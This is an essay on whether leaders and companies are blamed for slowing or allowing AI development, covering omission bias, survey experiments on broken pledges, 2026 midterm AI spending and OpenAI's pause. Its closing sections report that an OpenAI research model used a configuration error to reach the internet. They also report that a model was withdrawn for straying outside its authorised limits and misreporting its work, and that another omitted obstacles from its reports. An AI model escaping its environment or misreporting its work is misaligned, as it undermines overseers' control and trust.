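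In another experiment, 50 students chose between pairs of similar options, such as two schemes for repaying student loans. Sometimes they had to press a key to stop a change from going ahead. When students switched their choice depending on which option required action, 72 per cent of the switches favoured inaction. When they switched depending on which option was the status quo, 51 per cent favoured the status quo, about what chance would produce.

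This experiment is the closest of these to the AI case. The students were reluctant to act but had no particular attachment to the way things were. This suggests that a country could drift into far more powerful AI partly because stopping it would require action. But the samples were small, the decisions were fairly trivial, and Ritov and Baron measured choice and regret instead of blame.

### Four ways it could go wrong

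The three explanations make the same prediction about a leader who starts a war and loses it, because the leader caused the war, meant to fight it and broke with the normal condition of peace. In AI, their predictions can differ. None of the experiments described here involved AI, so the predictions that follow are inferences.

Suppose the US government leaves AI companies alone, and a new AI system gets out of control and shuts down hospitals. People looking for a cause will first consider the system and the company that built it. If they judge by intention instead, they will find that officials didn't want this to happen, though officials who ignored a warning may seem not to have cared. Norm theory predicts that people will blame the government little as long as leaving AI alone is normal, and more if there have been earlier accidents or if most other countries have imposed limits.

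Suppose instead that the government orders a one-year halt, and a Chinese company takes the lead or a new treatment reaches patients a year late. The government has done something deliberate, unusual and easy to connect to the loss. All three explanations predict that people would blame it more for this than for standing by.

The government's critics would still have to show that the treatment would otherwise have arrived on time, whereas people in experiments usually know what would have happened because the experimenter tells them. The same uncertainty would hide a success, since nobody would see the disaster that the halt had prevented. The government also couldn't count on extra credit for acting. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always judged acts worse than omissions when both led to the worse outcome, but only sometimes judged acts better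 when both led to the better one.

Suppose a company trains a system that does harm. The causal explanation predicts heavy blame. The explanation based on intention predicts less, because the company presumably didn't want the harm, just as OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. Norm theory predicts less blame for a company that did what its rivals do, and more for one that skipped a safety test they all run.

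Finally, suppose a company pauses and rivals take its customers. The directors can pause partly by omission, since they can simply not approve the next large training run. The causal explanation predicts that they will get little blame, because the rivals' progress is the obvious cause of the loss. But pausing is unusual, so norm theory predicts that investors and staff will blame them. Because the two predictions differ, an experiment on this case could help show which explanation is right.

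| | Causation | Intention | Norm theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaves AI alone and harm follows | Little blame; the company is the obvious cause | Little, unless officials ignored a clear danger | Little while few limits are normal, more after earlier accidents |
| Government slows AI and a benefit or lead is lost | Much, if people can trace the loss to the order | Some; it meant to slow AI but not to cause the loss | Much, because such an order is rare |
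| Company trains a system that does harm | Much | Some, and more if it knew the danger | Less if it followed industry practice |
| Company pauses and loses ground | Little; rivals are the obvious cause | Some, because the pause is deliberate | Much from investors, while pauses are rare |

### Why governments have more cover than companies

The default course protects politicians better than it protects executives, because only the politicians can present the harm as an omission.

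If avoiding blame were all that mattered, omission bias would make governments reluctant to restrain AI and companies reluctant to build it. Companies build it anyway, presumably because they expect to profit and may never do any harm. Their investors may also blame them for pausing.

A company does have one excuse like the soldier's, which is that a rival would have built the same system, so the harm would have happened without it. About half of the students accepted a similar excuse from the soldier, but they knew the message would have been lost anyway. A company would have to persuade people that its rivals would have made the same mistake.

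Handfield and colleagues' experiment comes closer to showing how people might divide blame between a company and a government. They had groups of five play a game for real money. One player could press a red button, which earned that player 40 units of the game's currency and cost another player 120. Two others could then undo the victim's loss by pressing a green button, at a cost of 40. If the loss stood, the fifth player could propose fines for the player who pressed red and for those who didn't press green, and the victim could accept or reject them. Pressing the red button resembles a company's decision to train a risky system, and pressing the green one resembles a government's decision to step in.

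Across the experiments, which involved 580 people, players tended to punish the harmful act more than the failure to repair it, but they also punished many of the failures. A substantial share thought it equally fair to punish both, and fined accordingly. In another version, two players had to press red to cause the harm and only one player could undo it, rather like a country with several AI companies and one national government. Players were then somewhat more willing to punish the one who had failed to help, though they still punished acts more overall.

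The game suggests that standing by only partly protects a government from blame. The game also leaves out official duty, which might reduce that protection further. And governments do more than stand by. If officials had approved the data centre where a company trained a harmful system, people could blame them for that approval.

A public refusal may also be worse for a politician than silence. Feldman and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged acts and omissions about equally immoral when they had clear evidence that the person who did nothing had deliberately done wrong. President Trump publicly rejected the calls for a slowdown, so he would find it hard to claim later that the question had never come up. Pointing out that Congress also did nothing might not help him, since very few students in Spranca and colleagues' experiments thought a silent witness less to blame because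 someone else had also kept silent. Whether blame would lose him or any other leader votes is a separate question.

### Asking whether the preference for the default is a bias

Someone may want to leave AI development alone for good reasons, or merely because they prefer the way things are, which psychologists call status quo bias. It would help to be able to tell the two apart. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four classic choice problems and found strong evidence of the bias in three of them. They also retell the story of a small German town that had to move to make way for a mine. The authorities offered to pay for a new layout, and the residents chose one much like the old town's, which had developed haphazardly over centuries.

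In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to check for status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to reduce or to increase some quantity, they should be able to explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, the bias is a likely reason for their view.

Suppose a senator opposes halving the speed of AI progress. If she would welcome doubling it, she passes the test, although she may be wrong. If she thinks doubling it would be reckless, she needs a reason to think that today's speed is close to the best one. It would be a lucky coincidence if it were, because today's speed results from company budgets, chip supply and competition, and nobody chose it for the public's benefit.

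The result depends on which quantity we ask about. We can ask a campaigner who wants to freeze AI at its present level the same question about capability instead of speed. If she would not want today's systems to be less capable, she has to explain why the best level is the one AI has reached this year. She could give as a reason that today's systems are useful and have not yet caused a catastrophe.

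The main objection to the test is that the present state often deserves some preference. Xiao and colleagues list several reasons that philosophers and economists have given: change can be expensive, its results are uncertain, and an arrangement that has worked so far will probably go on working. They doubt that these reasons explain the whole bias, since people in the original experiments favoured the status quo even when switching costs were ruled out. In AI, though, the cost of changing speed could be large, because companies have signed contracts and rivals may not slow down too.

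The argument from uncertainty is weaker for AI than for a town's layout, where residents who keep the old plan know what they will get. If a country keeps AI's present rate of progress, it will soon have systems that nobody has ever used, so it cannot rely much on the earlier ones having worked out well.

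## Do publics punish leaders for acting, for holding back or for changing course?

People can blame a leader for something and still vote for him. Political scientists have measured support more directly, with surveys that describe an imaginary foreign crisis and ask whether people approve of how the president handled it. Most of this work concerns audience costs, the support a leader loses by breaking a public commitment. The surveys also measure how people judge a president who simply acts or stays out, a choice closer to the one between restraining AI companies and leaving them alone.

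### Inventing a crisis

In 1994, the political scientist James Fearon argued that voters can punish a president for an empty threat because it damages the country's credibility, and that an opponent who knows this has more reason to believe the president's threats.

Public punishment for empty threats is hard to study from history. Leaders who expect heavy punishment for an empty threat avoid making one, so the cases historians can study are mostly those where the punishment was light. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by surveying people about an invented crisis. Some read that a country had invaded its neighbour and that the president stayed out. Others read that the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, and 72 per cent of respondents said they disapproved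 because he had said one thing and done another.

Failing to carry out a threat to use force is called backing out. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) reasoned that if people dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. They call this backing in. Abraham Lincoln, for example, said in his 1861 inaugural address that he would not invade the southern states. He kept to that for weeks after the attack on Fort Sumter, but at the end of June he authorised an offensive in Virginia.

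### Six versions of one president

In the summer of 2014, Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The sample was younger, better educated and more male than the American public. Each person read one of six versions of a story, chosen at random, so about 370 people read each version. In every version, a foreign country invaded its neighbour, and the president said either that the United States would stay out or that it would send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and he either sent troops or did not. In two versions, he changed course and cited new information.

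| What the president said first | What he then did | Reason for changing course | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | – | 51% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops (backed in) | None given | 41% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops (backed in) | New information | 51% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | – | 53% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent none (backed out) | None given | 29% |
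| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent none (backed out) | New information | 65% |

Of the two presidents who kept their word, one went to war and the other didn't, yet people approved of them almost equally, at 53 and 51 per cent. These respondents showed no general preference for acting or for holding back. This doesn't contradict omission bias, which concerns harm, because respondents didn't learn how the war went or what became of the invaded country.

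To isolate the punishment for inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing. A president who threatened to send troops but didn't was 22 points less popular than one who promised to stay out and did (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 30). A president who promised to stay out but then sent troops was 12 points less popular than one who threatened to send them and did (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 19).

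A president deciding what to do next has more approval to gain from carrying out a threat of war than from keeping a promise to stay out. After a threat, his approval is 24 points higher if he carries it out than if he backs down (53 against 29). After a promise to stay out, it is only 10 points higher if he keeps the promise than if he breaks it (51 against 41).

That push may still be too weak to make him fight. If he expects to lose the war, and expects defeat to lower his approval by more than 24 points, he is better off backing out. Tomz did not compare how much approval a leader loses by making an empty threat with how much he loses by going to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, considered this a serious gap and ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

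### Do people dislike the inconsistency or the threat?

Levy and colleagues had no theory predicting which reversal people would punish more. One possible reason for the difference is the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people punish leaders both for being inconsistent and for threatening force in the first place, and they call the second punishment a belligerence cost. The usual experiment mixes the two because it compares a president who makes a threat and then backs out with one who stays out and never makes a threat.

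We can use the figures in the table to roughly separate the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for making a threat. Suppose a president loses *i* points for inconsistency and *t* points for making a threat, whether or not he carries it out. The president who backs out loses both, so *i* + *t* = 22. The president who backs in loses only *i*, but he is compared with a president who made a threat and lost *t*, so *i* − *t* = 12. That gives 17 points for inconsistency and 5 for the threat. If so, the usual experiment exaggerates the dislike of inconsistency by 5 points, and the difference between the two reversals needs no other explanation.

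This result is fragile. With groups of about 370, the margin of error for the difference between two penalties is roughly 10 points, and the difference here is 10 points. Levy and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but it must be close to the threshold.

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 with a different result. It found a penalty for backing out but none for backing in. In the equations above, this would make *i* and *t* equal, so people would mind a broken promise no more than they mind a threat. The preprint suggests that researchers may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that it matters only at certain times or in some contexts. The Taliban took Kabul that August as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, which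 may have affected how people felt about presidents who keep out of wars.

The penalty for backing out is therefore much better supported than the penalty for backing in. All three experiments found a penalty for backing out, while the two that also tested backing in had conflicting results.

Even the penalty for backing out may have little to do with broken promises. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) describes experiments that Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis published as *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* They think voters mainly judge competence, meaning whether a leader gets the result voters want or expect. In one experiment, apparent incompetence accounted for a 28 per cent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. In another, Americans disapproved even of foreign leaders who backed down, which would be odd if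 they cared about their own country's reputation.

Some of Levy and colleagues' other results fit this account. Backing out made people over 30 points more likely to call the president incompetent, but backing in added only 8 points. Each reversal made people over 30 points more likely to think other countries would doubt future American threats and promises. Levy and colleagues stress this loss of credibility, but it was about the same for both reversals, so perceived incompetence seems to better explain why backing out reduced approval more.

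Voters may be glad to see a leader drop a threat that would hurt them. In a survey experiment reported in *Trade Rage*, Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported his backing down, probably because they did not want to bear the cost as consumers. A pause in AI might also hurt ordinary people, for example if they lost access to better tools at work.

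### When an excuse works

Approval of the president who backed out rose from 29 to 65 per cent when he cited new information. He said he had learned that the conflict was not in American interests, and respondents also read that military experts agreed the country should stay out. His approval was then 14 points higher than that of the president who had stayed out all along.

The people who read this version were probably rewarding a decision that looked well informed, rather than the initial threat. They had been told that experts favoured staying out, while the other group had not. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a similar pattern in 2012. In their study, 39 per cent approved of a president who backed down on new information and 33 per cent approved of one who never got involved, though that gap could be due to chance.

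The same excuse raised approval less for backing in, from 41 to 51 per cent. Many respondents may already have assumed that the president had an excuse. When the survey gave no reason for the change, people were 8 points more likely to believe that new information had led the president to back in than to back out, and Levy and colleagues don't know why.

They also point out that the president attached a condition to the threat, saying he would act "if the attack continued". The promise to stay out had no conditions, and people may have taken it to mean only that he would stay out for now. If so, a president who later sent troops had not clearly broken his word.

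### Who can afford to change course

Richard Nixon made his name as an anti-communist, and in 1972 he visited Mao's China. Americans still say only Nixon could have gone. They mean that a hawk, known for being tough on foreign enemies, can make peace more easily than a dove, known for preferring compromise.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, found in a series of survey experiments that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation. In *The Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control treaties, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) agree that dovish presidents have a credibility problem when they call for fewer weapons, presumably because voters expect them to say so whatever the facts. But Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove can overcome this problem by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators.

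The closest thing to a hawk in AI politics is someone known for wanting to build AI quickly. By this reasoning, President Trump could probably win support for a slowdown more easily than a senator who has warned about AI for years, because nobody could say he had always wanted one. The senator would need backing from experts with no obvious reason to exaggerate. The AI company employees who signed July's letter know the technology, but sceptics may think they have a stake in the rules. These studies concern foreign enemies and weapons, so the comparison with AI is only suggestive.

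An international slowdown also needs a rival's cooperation, which a hawk may find harder to get than a dove would. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that hawks who make a conciliatory gesture may face difficulties abroad that offset their advantage at home. A Chinese official who has heard Trump say that whoever wins AI wins might reasonably wonder whether an offer from him to slow down was a trick.

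Party loyalty may not protect a leader who changes course. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment run between the 2016 election and Trump's inauguration, found that Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for threats he didn't carry out. Because the experiment was about foreign threats and took place before he was in office, it is weak evidence of how Republicans would react now if he reversed himself on AI.

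### Two predictions about a broken pledge to pause

Suppose a president promises to halt the training of more capable AI if a government test finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A model fails the test, and he lets the training continue. Would he lose support like a president who threatened to go to war and then stayed out, or like one who promised to stay out and then went in?

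In the war experiments, a pledge to act commits the president to a course that is usually riskier than holding back, although war can be safer than letting an invader win. A pledge to pause AI also commits the president to act, but the action is the cautious course.

If people judge the pledge by its form, breaking it resembles backing out, because the president said he would act and then didn't. The public would probably punish him heavily. The pledge also named its trigger, so the breach would be easy to see. But a good excuse would probably help him a great deal. If he said that experts had re-examined the test and found the danger much smaller than they had feared, he might end up more popular than if he had never made the pledge.

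If the content of the pledge matters, breaking it resembles backing in, because the president promised caution and then took the riskier course. The penalty should be smaller if Levy and colleagues' figures hold, and there might be none if the replication's do. People might already assume he had learned something reassuring, so an excuse would help him less. At best, it would make him about as popular as a president who had always said he would let training continue.

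The named trigger makes the first prediction slightly more plausible, at least when an outside body runs the test and publishes the result. When a company tests its own model, people may never learn that it reached the trigger. The form of a company's pledge is also less clear, since its directors can stop by not approving the next training run. And a company answers to customers, investors and staff, whom none of these experiments studied. The question is practical for companies as well as presidents, since Anthropic changed its pledge to pause in 2026.

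People may care mostly about whether they wanted the pause. Most Americans in the poll that Roussel and colleagues cite wanted proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence. If they wanted the pause, Nomikos's account predicts that the president would lose support for denying it, whatever kind of pledge he had made. If they minded the downsides of a pause more than the danger of superintelligence, they might be as forgiving as the voters in the tariff experiment.

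### An experiment that could separate them

A survey could test the two predictions with four pledges, which differ in whether the president promises to act and in whether he promises the safer course.

| The president's pledge | What it commits him to | How he breaks it | Penalty if form matters | Penalty if content matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To halt training if a model fails a safety test | Acting, for safety | Lets training continue | Large | Small |
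| Not to approve the next training run if a model fails the test | Holding back, for safety | Approves the run | Small | Small |
| To fund a crash programme if China takes the lead | Acting, at more risk | Doesn't fund it | Large | Large |
| Not to interfere with the companies | Holding back, at more risk | Orders a halt | Small | Large |

The middle two pledges have the same structure as the promises and threats in the war experiments, so the two predictions are the same for them. The predictions differ for the first and last pledges, so testing those would show which prediction is right.

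The researchers should compare presidents who do the same thing in the end, as Levy and colleagues did. For example, they could compare the president who promised to halt training but let it continue with one who promised not to interfere and kept his word. The trigger should be equally clear in every pledge. Nomikos would add that respondents need to know what experts expect to happen, since otherwise they will guess, and their guesses may differ between versions.

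The groups should also be larger than in 2014. With 1,000 people in each, the margin of error on the difference between two penalties would be about 6 points, small enough to detect a gap of 10. Four pledges, each kept or broken, would need 8,000 people. Versions in which something goes wrong afterwards would also be worth adding, because a president who broke a pledge to halt training might lose little support until a model hurt someone.

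### Voters who reward relief more than prevention

In real elections, voters often judge leaders when they already know whether a disaster happened. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

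Slowing AI before it has done serious harm resembles spending on preparedness, so a president should expect little reward from voters for it. He may do worse than a president who pays for flood defences, because a slowdown has more obvious losers and the harm it is meant to prevent is less familiar to most people.

The early months of COVID-19 suggest that attitudes can change quickly once people see the harm. Damien Bol and colleagues used a survey that happened to be running in Western Europe in March and April 2020 to compare people who answered just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after. Lockdowns stopped much of ordinary life, yet they raised trust in government and increased the share of people who intended to vote for the leader's party.

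The lockdowns may not fully explain the rise in trust. Dominik Schraff studied political trust in the Netherlands during the same weeks and concluded that it rose because infections were spreading rapidly, not because of the lockdown. Frightened people may rally to whoever is in charge. If that happened after an AI disaster, a president might gain support whether or not he slowed the companies down. The prospect of popularity would then give him little reason to choose restraint, though restraint would also seem unlikely to ruin him.

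Both studies cover only the first weeks of the pandemic, when people could follow the daily deaths and see what the restrictions were for. An AI accident might be over within hours, and a pause that followed it would again be preventing harm that nobody could see. Support for the pause might fade long before it had achieved its purpose.

A president who wants to act before any disaster could partly make up for this with a public pledge. Voters can't see the accident that a halt would prevent, but they can check whether a model failed a test and whether he then kept his promise. However, a president who expects voters to punish him for breaking such a pledge has good reason not to make it, or to make it so vague that nobody could tell if he had broken it. The same problem made audience costs hard to find in the historical record.

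## Who has paid a price so far, those who slowed AI or those who pushed it on?

The experiments on audience costs used invented presidents and crises. By late November 2026, real events had also provided some evidence. Americans had voted in midterm elections on which the AI industry and its critics spent heavily, and OpenAI had halted some of its training and dropped a model it had planned to release.

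A politician or company pays a price for what they did about AI only if somebody withholds a vote, an investment, an order or their labour because of it. Disapproval alone doesn't count, since a voter can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then choose a senator based on grocery prices.

### What Americans think of the pace

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent thought too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. The share who thought it was too quick was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and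 larger for each party, so Republicans could be split almost evenly.

A respondent gives up nothing by saying that AI is moving too fast. Some earlier polls did include a trade-off. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In an Axios Harris poll earlier that year, 77 per cent of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 per cent preferred rapid progress with some mistakes (The Daily Beast, 2025, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*).

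Both questions make slowness sound as if it has little downside. Few people will say they favor mistakes, and some of Gallup's respondents may have been thinking about their personal data rather than superintelligence. The wording may also affect which groups look worried. In the Harris poll, baby boomers favored a careful approach more than Generation Z did, but in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

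CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month as AP-NORC's, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Even a slowdown could have consequences they dislike, and the one President Trump talks about most is losing to China.

In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important to the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did. But respondents could call every aim important, so they didn't have to choose. Researchers could make them choose by asking everyone about the same slowdown but telling a random half that Chinese companies would carry on regardless. Comparing the two groups' answers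 would show how much support for slowing down remains when people hear the president's main argument.

Some people the Associated Press interviewed about the poll described AI as something that advances by itself. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, thought that AI progresses quickly on its own once it gets going, and the speed didn't bother her. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears for his job, saw nothing he could do to control it. But Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, blamed the president for standing by and allowing the companies "to do whatever they want".

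Like her, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, though some of them would presumably disapprove of anything he did. Twenty-three per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A voter who wants slower AI but thinks both parties will get it wrong has little reason to switch sides because of it.

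### Money on both sides of the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections, focused on AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's fundraising group. NDTV Profit reported the election results shortly after the vote on 3 November.

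| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

On these figures, Leading the Future won 85 per cent of the time and Public First 59 per cent. The gap is weak evidence of a victory for those who want faster AI, because the two networks chose their candidates differently. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on such seats. Backing a candidate who is sure to win raises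 a group's success rate and may gain it an ally in Congress, but it doesn't show what voters want.

Many voters couldn't have known that AI was involved. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes advertisements, paid for by the two networks, that praised one candidate for standing up to drug companies and another for her loyalty to Trump. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, was about American technology investment and beating China, and didn't mention AI either. When candidates won with this kind of help, their voters were not endorsing rapid AI development.

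The winners Leading the Future backed did not necessarily endorse its agenda. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it helped most, called for federal guardrails.

### Two defeats

Alex Bores is the best-known politician whose support for restraint may have kept him out of Congress. As a member of New York's state assembly, he co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, which he lost in June.

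However, Public First spent about $15 million to help Bores, nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who disliked Bores's views on AI would have gained little by choosing Lasher. NDTV Profit calls the defeat perhaps Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), one observer noted that the group had not celebrated the defeat, and took this as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs". Leading the Future's spending may have hurt him, but the result is hard to see as a vote against restraint.

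The same Axios report describes Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who resisted White House pressure to drop a bill on AI transparency. He attacked the AI industry's election money during his campaign and won his race for the state senate. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who were behind AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in Congress in November with Public First's help.

Darline Graham's defeat suggests the opposite of Bores's. Graham was the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Estimates of what groups linked to Leading the Future spent on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. AI was clearly part of the campaign, but Democrats were winning in unlikely places across the country that night, and Graham might have lost even if nobody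 had mentioned data centres.

### How much of it was about party

Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping them. But a president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes national conditions that worked strongly against Republicans. It also reports that both AI networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries, so in many districts the November vote was hardly a contest between the two networks.

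Being a Republican seems to have hurt candidates more than their views on AI did, though a handful of races can't settle the matter. If voters had mainly been punishing support for fast AI development, the Republicans whom Public First helped should have done better than those whom Leading the Future helped. But in the closest races, most Republicans with help from either group lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in his Republican primary in Alabama, and in November he lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Republicans.

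White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI industry money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This is limited evidence about AI because White counts the two industries together, and cryptocurrency groups supplied much of the money, including more than $64 million in the Ohio Senate race.

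The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) provides the best evidence that AI lost Republicans votes. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed having data centres built in their communities. Of these opponents, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after adjustment for party, ideology and demographic differences.

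That makes it less likely that opposition to data centres was merely a sign of already being a Democrat. But dislike of Trump could still have caused the opposition, rather than resulted from it. Trump praised data centres loudly, and some people who were tired of him for other reasons may have turned against data centres because he liked them.

Polls also differ on how much AI mattered to voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The two findings are probably compatible, because a voter can have several major factors and still decide on one of them. CBS also found that most Republicans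 opposed a new data centre in their own area but still voted Republican.

### Voting against a building

The only votes on AI that didn't also involve choosing between parties were on 41 local measures concerning data centres or related development. The side that opposed development won 40 of them. The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio.

But these votes are about data centres. When the survey researchers asked people to explain in their own words why they were opposed, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the price of electricity and water. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. A town could dislike the noise of a data centre and still be happy for a company to train a more powerful model in the next state.

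CBS found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. The NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected more harm than good from AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about any particular thing AI had done.

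A data centre also differs from AI development in who has to act. It gets built only if somebody buys the land, applies for a permit and starts digging, so residents who vote against it are defending a fixed status quo against an identifiable builder. The experiments on omission bias suggest that they would blame the builder. When a president declines to slow down AI companies, development continues by default, and voters have no fixed status quo to defend or builder to stop. The local votes are therefore poor evidence that people will punish a leader who merely lets AI development continue.

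They may still slow AI development by leaving companies fewer places to put new chips. Someone in Ohio who voted to protect the local water supply may have done more to restrain AI than someone who told AP-NORC pollsters that it was developing too fast.

### Politicians who never spoke up

Counting winners and losers leaves out the politicians who avoided talking about AI. Suppose a congressman wants limits on AI, sees what Leading the Future spent against Bores, and decides to talk about roads instead. The group has influenced him without spending anything on his race.

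People who closely followed the AI industry's election spending disagreed about its effect. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours tighter rules on election spending, said before the vote that the spending was "absolutely working". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would be more afraid of voters on this issue than of the industry's spending.

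If Jacquez is right, politicians now have more to fear from supporting AI companies than from opposing them. In the summer, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found no candidate clearly winning or losing because of AI alone. By November, dozens of Democrats had won after campaigning against big technology companies, and other politicians may copy them whether or not that was why they won. Trump hasn't joined them, and days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

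### Eleven days at OpenAI

The clearest case of restraint by a company in 2026 came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. It did so after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. On 1 October the company resumed both reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and internal use of its most advanced models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. It also cut off the models' internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the restart on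 23 October, about three weeks later.

The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to launch in October. At the end of September, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped it over safety concerns. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised limits or at telling users what work it had done.

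OpenAI held Astra back because it was unreliable, but kept releasing other models. By late October it was selling GPT-6.1 Terra, even though that model meets the company's own "Critical" threshold for dangerous cybersecurity ability, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. In its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the new model did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Those comparisons are with the model already on sale, not the cancelled one, which may have been worse.

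Anthropic's main act of restraint is harder to judge so far. It has delayed the early training of its next model until January 2027, so any customers it loses by having an older product will probably leave next year. Anthropic also suspended two models in the summer, but it did so to obey a government order.

### Investors

OpenAI started raising money at about the time of the pause. It wanted $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Early in November it closed a first instalment of $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, and expected to raise up to $20 billion in all. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the original target valuation at $1.5 trillion.

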